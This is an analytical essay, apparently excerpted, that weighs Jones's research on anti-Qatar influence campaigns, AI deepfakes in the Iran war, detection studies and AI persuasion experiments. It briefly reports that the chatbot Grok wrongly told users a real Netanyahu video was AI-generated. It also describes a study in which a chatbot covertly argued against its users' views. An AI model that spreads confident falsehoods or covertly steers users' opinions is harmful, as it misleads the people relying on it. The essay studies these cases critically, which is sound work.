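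The Hebrew folder names and the internet address are much more specific clues than the timetable, which would fit Doha or Riyadh equally well. Qatar and Saudi Arabia also work from Sunday to Thursday, and their clocks match Israel's in summer. An operator could fake either the folder names or the address, but faking both would take some planning. Moore's involvement shows only that the material reached him, not that he knew who made it. Jones and Dsouza also note that Israeli influence specialists were planning an operation to smear Qatar around the time the ads started, but the similar timing doesn't prove that this was the same operation.

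This evidence makes it likely that some of the people who ran the campaign worked in Israel, but it doesn't show who paid them. Jones explains in his work on "deception supply chains" that firms in one country often run campaigns for clients in another. Yet two days after publication, he attributed the election ads to "Israel-backed entities". YAC News goes further and calls it an Israeli propaganda campaign. The evidence supports only the report's position that the ultimate client is unknown.

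### What platforms could check

Meta took $1.2 million from this advertiser and, according to Jones, said it didn't know who was behind the campaign. That is believable, because the operators bought ads through accounts and companies in Vietnam, Brazil and Belgium, and through TikTok advertisers with German names. A man in Vietnam told Jones and Dsouza that he had sold his services to someone over Telegram. A Brazilian agency said it was winding down and had sold its Google advertising accounts to a person on Facebook, who had since deleted their profile.

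The report's chapter "The accountability gap" covers each platform's transparency failures and the revenue from each ad. Jones and Dsouza also list the operators' evasion methods: disposable identities, payment through a rotating set of third-party companies, and ways of keeping ads from being classed as political. That classification matters because platforms usually ask political advertisers to disclose more.

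A plausible reason for Meta's inaction is that checking who is behind every reseller would be expensive and would drive away small advertisers. It is unlikely that Meta was protecting its income from this one client, since $1.2 million is a tiny part of annual revenue of more than $160 billion. A platform doesn't need to check every advertiser equally, though. Newly created pages that attack the same foreign government in many countries, with ads paid for through unrelated companies, are unusual enough to justify asking who the client is.

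Jones and Dsouza also criticise Meta's report on the takedown for leaving out the campaign's xenophobia and Islamophobia. Meta removes such networks for deceptive behaviour, whatever their message, so it could explain the removal without describing the racism. But users who had seen the ads would have learned little from the report about what the people behind the campaign wanted them to believe.

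*AI-Driven Influence Operations*, from TRENDS Research & Advisory in Abu Dhabi, recommends mandatory labels for AI-generated content and more identity checks for people who open social media accounts, but neither would have helped much. A label on a parody song would have shown viewers that AI made it but not who paid to show it to them. An identity check might have found only the man in Vietnam or the agency in Brazil. Identity checks can also endanger ordinary users. TRENDS notes that the UAE punishes posts in support of the Muslim Brotherhood and that fake identities make such laws harder to enforce. Much of Jones's earlier work is about governments that punish people for what they post, and a register of real names would make it easier for them to do so.

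When the advertiser is known, a platform still has to decide whether to accept an ad. In August 2025 Jones criticised Google and X for running ads from Israel's foreign ministry that he said whitewashed famine in Gaza. The ministry had spent more than $138,000 on targeting Germany alone between May and July. The client wasn't hidden, so he was objecting to the ads' content, and disclosure rules wouldn't resolve that objection.

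### The choice of cases

Jones works in Qatar, and the campaign he has documented in most detail targeted Qatar. He is also a fellow at the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, the Doha think tank that organised the panel on *The Qatar Plot* (Informed Comment, 2024). A critic could reasonably ask whether he would spend three years investigating a campaign that Qatar had paid for.

Some influence campaigns may have promoted Qatar's interests. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, described a campaign it called "Operation Red Card", which praised Qatar's rulers and was hostile to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Facebook attributed it to an Indian marketing firm. It was small, with 122 assets (accounts, pages and the like) and about 100,000 followers. *Qatar Influence Operations* (2026), a memo from FDD, a Washington think tank that is critical of Qatar, alleges that a more recent "suspected"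 pro-Qatar network includes Eekad, which presents itself as a fact-checking organisation. Jones's best-known investigations don't concern pro-Qatar campaigns.

This is a good reason not to treat his cases as a survey of who runs influence operations in the region, but a much weaker reason to doubt the cases themselves. Meta independently found and removed the 2024 network, and gave a higher figure for its spending than Jones did. Other researchers have found separate campaigns against Qatar. DFRLab's *UAE Facebook pages targeted Qatar and Muslim Brotherhood* (2019) covers dozens of assets that Facebook removed and traced to a marketing firm in the UAE. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) mentions another network, identified by OpenAI, in which one cluster of accounts portrayed Qatari investment as a threat to the American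 way of life.

The 2026 report also gives critics a lot to check, since it lists every page, channel and advertiser in an appendix and sorts its key numbers by level of confidence. Dsouza has worked mostly elsewhere, including at the MIT Media Lab and the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to Dsouza and Jones. AFP contacted people connected to the first campaign for its own story, and Le Monde covered the second report on the day it came out. Bias is more likely to matter where the data are insufficient and Jones has to choose his wording, as with "Israel-backed entities".

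TRENDS, also based in the Gulf, uses three case studies: the Islamic State group, the Muslim Brotherhood and Iran, all enemies of the UAE's government. It says it chose them to represent different levels of capacity, from a diminished terrorist group to a state. It includes no campaigns by Gulf governments, although Facebook had by then publicly traced one operation to a firm in the UAE.

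## Detection, doubt and trust in information

Jones thinks false material spreads in a crisis largely because of timing. He told Ward that verified information often arrives late in a fast-moving conflict, leaving a gap that misinformation fills immediately. Worried people want to know what is happening, outrage makes them share claims before anyone has checked them, and corrections rarely reach as many people as the original claim. A rumour can fill the gap just as quickly without AI, but AI lets someone fill it with a picture of the event, which many people will find more convincing.

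### How much faster falsehood travels

Jones also told Ward, without giving a source, that false information can spread "up to ten times faster" than accurate reporting. The figure may come from *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), in which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is a tweet and the chain of retweets that follows from it. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the rumours true or false.

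True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about twenty times as long to pass through a chain of ten retweets. False rumours got through 19 retweets almost ten times as fast as true ones got through ten, which is close to Jones's number. The gap remained when the researchers removed bots, so bots don't explain it. Replies to the false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust, which roughly fits what Jones says about outrage.

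"Up to ten times" is a defensible description of old Twitter data. However, the true items in those data were rumours that fact-checkers had investigated, and most accurate reporting never gets a fact-check. Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size from the same data and found that most of the differences in depth and breadth disappeared, though false rumours still tended to grow larger. Jones offers no measurement for the Iran war. The gap may have changed since 2017, because X now pays some users for impressions, which Twitter didn't do then.

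### Checking a picture

In the DAWN interview, Jones advises people to slow down before sharing anything. They should find the first account that posted the material and look at its record, run a reverse image search to see whether the picture is older than the event, and check whether reputable journalists or open-source researchers have confirmed it. He also lists visual errors to look for: garbled text on signs, misshapen hands, repeating patterns in smoke or crowds, and light that doesn't match the scene. He adds that these "are not foolproof".

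Later he told Ward that "earlier tell-tale glitches have been eliminated". If that is true, the list of visual errors is no longer useful. The rest of the advice still applies, because it concerns where a picture came from and who has confirmed it. Reverse image search can still find recycled clips, but not newly generated scenes.

"Eliminated" is a slight exaggeration. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 student volunteers silent five-second clips of one person speaking. The viewers recognised 52.6 percent of the clips from seven recent video generators as fake, compared with 70 to 75 percent of the fakes from two other collections, which mostly contained face swaps and animated faces.

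Detection rates varied widely by generator. Viewers spotted about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2 percent of those that LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, generated from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake almost as often, 24 percent of the time, so they evidently couldn't tell these LTX clips from real footage. A propagandist could do the same with one genuine photograph of a politician.

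These error rates make looking for glitches risky, even though the viewers did better than guessing overall. Suppose that people flag 52.6 percent of fakes and 24 percent of real clips, and that they watch 1,000 clips:

| Fakes among the 1,000 clips | Clips people flag as fake | Share of flagged clips that are real | Share of unflagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 269 | 80% | 6% |
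| 500 | 383 | 31% | 38% |

When fakes are rare, most clips that people call fake are genuine, but when fakes are common, more than a third of the clips that pass inspection are fake. Jones's remark to Ward that looking real is no longer sufficient evidence fits the case where fakes are common. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, addresses the other case in its guide to war imagery, which warns readers about false claims that something was made with AI.

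Software doesn't solve the problem yet. Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detectors whose developers had trained them on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. A detector gives each video a suspicion score. The usual measure of its quality is how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, and guessing would get 50 percent. The nine detectors got between 44 and 70 percent on the new clips.

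Retraining one of the best detectors on clips from a single newer generator raised its score on Google's Veo 3.1 from 77 to 96 percent, but retraining it on clips from another generator made it slightly worse. Detectors can therefore catch up with newer fakes, but a journalist who relies on one needs to know what its developers trained it on. Three of the nine detectors scored around 80 percent on the LTX clips that fooled people, so combining software with human judgement is probably better than using either alone.

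Asking a crowd also helps somewhat. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people post pictures and videos for others to judge. On 285 posts where the poster knew the answer, the crowd was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always answering "real". The crowd mistook a third of the real items for AI, and the odds of that mistake rose by about 16 percent a month over the year.

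Elmas also classified about 10,700 comments in which users gave reasons. About 70 percent cited a visual detail, and only 4 percent involved tracing the item to its source. The forum's rule against giving away answers probably lowers the 4 percent figure, and posters may choose real pictures because they look strange. Even so, users seem to rely mostly on visual details, the weakest part of Jones's advice.

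### The burning aircraft carrier

Early in the war, videos spread that supposedly showed the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire after an Iranian attack. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* reports that Donald Trump phoned a general, who told him that nobody had fired a bullet at the ship. Trump called the episode his "first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it".

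At least two of the videos were not made with generative AI. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, found that one had been online since June 2025, when it accompanied a similar claim during an earlier war. It appears to come from the video game Arma 3. Full Fact's *Old video of burning US ship shared with incorrect claims* identified another as real footage of a 2020 fire on the USS Bonhomme Richard in San Diego.

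Someone who checked the San Diego video for AI glitches should have found none and might have concluded that the Lincoln was burning. A reverse image search had a good chance of exposing both clips, because both were old. Checking for confirmation of the fire would have helped wherever the video came from, since a serious fire on a ship with a crew of thousands would be hard to hide for long.

The case only loosely fits Jones's idea of a vacuum. American officials said on 1 March that no missile had come near the ship, so an official account was available early. But Iranian state media claimed a hit, according to a Reuters report that Tyla quotes, and people had to decide which government to believe. Trump then wrote that media outlets that "generated" the story should face treason charges. Reuters noted that Western outlets had not widely picked up the Iranian claim, so Trump was using a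 fake to attack news organisations that had mostly ignored it.

### Netanyahu's sixth finger

In the same month, many people decided that a real video was fake. On 11 March someone posted a video of a man who resembled Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lying on rubble. PolitiFact found signs of AI in it, including two rescue workers who seemed to merge. The next day Netanyahu gave his first press briefing of the war, and users shared a screenshot from it in which his hand seemed to have six fingers. They concluded that he was dead and that Israel was hiding his death with an AI double. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one such post had nearly five million views.

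What looked like a sixth finger in a video of Netanyahu was a shadow on his palm. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, points to the full video from Israel's Government Press Office, in which each hand has five fingers. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, reports that after fact-checkers had debunked the claim, Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence. Netanyahu released more videos to prove that he was alive, but the rumour that he was dead continued.

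The doubters were using one of the clues on Jones's list, an oddly shaped hand. Tracing the screenshot to the full video resolves the question about fingers, but the video came from the Israeli government, and people who thought the government was hiding a death had no reason to accept it. In a case like this, doubters also need confirmation from someone they trust who is independent of the government, such as a reporter who was in the room.

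The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when fakes are known to be common. The dividend depends on the same suspicion that worked against Netanyahu, who had to keep proving that a real press briefing was genuine. If a post calling that briefing AI can get five million views, an official who wants to deny a real atrocity can expect some people to believe the denial.

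*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes such a denial. On 28 February, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Jones told DAWN about other attempts to obscure who was responsible for the bombing, including suggestions that an Iranian missile was to blame and claims that it never happened.

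Doubt about what is real can also harm people with no political role. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. Their evidence was garbled lettering on his blanket, which is common on cheap mass-produced textiles. Jones also lists garbled text as a clue that an image is AI-generated, although he mentions it on buildings and signs.

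Alimardani and Rigot build their argument from cases, so they can't say how many people believed the denials. They also say that the distrust is older than AI. During the strikes of June 2025, many Iranians assumed that their government was inventing civilian deaths, because it had lied to them for decades. AI gives people who already distrust a government an easy reason to reject its evidence, but many of them would probably have rejected it anyway.

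### Blind epistemic power

In remarks that the Gulf Times published in July 2025, Jones also describes damage from the "blind epistemic power" of content that machines produce on a massive scale, often to exploit platform algorithms. He says this "noise" gradually weakens people's ability to tell trustworthy journalism from low-quality material.

A website that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day for advertising money, with no political motive, will still increase the proportion of unreliable pages that people find when they search for news about Sudan. Some people will believe what they read, while others will start to distrust everything, which also hurts the reporters who got the story right.

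There is decent evidence that the volume of AI-generated false content is high. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that it makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checks. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so this figure doesn't measure its share of what people see. Full Fact also asks how many of these fakes cause harm.

The evidence that people are losing the ability to judge what is real is weaker. On the Reddit forum, overall accuracy didn't fall significantly during the year. Users got better at catching AI and worse at recognising real material, which suggests growing suspicion more than confusion. People who join a forum about spotting AI are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

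### Effects on belief and attention

If fakes rarely change people's minds, Jones's concerns about them matter less. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, argue that predictions that AI would wreck elections ignored a lot of evidence that mass persuasion is difficult. Voters' choices depend on economic, cultural and personal factors that a few fake videos are unlikely to override. Their argument is a good reply to strong claims about elections, including Jones's about the anti-Qatar ads, but it has little bearing on whether people in a war zone believe a false report of a missile strike.

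Simon and Altay also think that alarm about AI can itself reduce trust. They cite an American survey in which four out of five people worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. The survey doesn't show that the coverage caused the worry, since worried people may read more about AI. But Simon and Altay's point still applies to Jones, because telling people that the glitches are gone gives them another reason to doubt a genuine press briefing, unless the warning comes with a way to confirm what is real. Jones offers one in his DAWN interview, but his remarks to Ward are mostly warnings.

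AI can persuade people once they are talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views about 5 points more than the humans did, but argues that there is still no evidence of such effects outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, offers an explanation: getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

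Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

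The result is relevant to Jones's worry that propagandists can influence chatbots by getting material into their sources. It is reassuring about slow, hidden shifts of opinion, at least when the topic comes up only occasionally. It is less reassuring about false facts, because a user who asks a chatbot what happened in Sudan yesterday may have no earlier view to defend. The experiment didn't involve fake pictures, so it doesn't test most of what Jones says about the Iran war.

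Propaganda can also work without changing beliefs. Jackson and Hendrix report that Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The stories claimed that he or his wife had bought things such as a Bugatti, a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The researchers counted posts on X before and after each story appeared, using word pairs such as "Cartier" and "Zelenskyy" that almost nobody had previously mentioned together. On average, a story accounted for about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after its release.

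This supports Jones's claim that propagandists can flood the information space and influence what people talk about. It doesn't show that anyone believed the stories, since a post that mocked or debunked the Cartier story also contained the word "Cartier". It also doesn't show what AI contributed, because the campaign spread its stories mainly through influencers. The 11 stories were also well documented, and less successful ones may have been harder to find.

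### Jones's remedies

Jones wants journalists to become "active players" in AI instead of passive users. He told the Gulf Times that it can analyse vast amounts of data and overcome language barriers, and that reporters from India to Latin America use language models to investigate corruption, track organised crime and uncover bias in algorithms. He recommends supporting independent journalism, passing "appropriate legislation", teaching AI literacy in newsrooms, and insisting on human involvement and ethical responsibility.

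Independent journalism is the most convincing of these, because it addresses both the vacuum and the doubt. Faster reporting from people on the scene leaves less time for a fake to spread, and a reporter with a good record can vouch for a real picture when a government can't. Such reporting is expensive, and Jones doesn't say who should pay for it.

Teaching AI literacy has some experimental support, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) concerns resistance to persuasion, which is a different skill from verifying a video. A newsroom course that mainly taught reporters to count fingers in suspected fakes could make them worse at verification. They would gain more from practice in tracing a clip to its first source, and from knowing that chatbots such as Grok can give confident but wrong answers about whether footage is real.

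The call for legislation is too vague to assess, but a recent decision in Britain shows one difficulty. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that the government rejected a ban, saying there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made something. That is a serious objection to a law that requires platforms to judge every video by its appearance, but a weaker one to a law that punishes people for deliberately impersonating a politician, since a court can also consider messages, payments and account records. Investigators would still have to find the person behind an anonymous account, who may be in another country.
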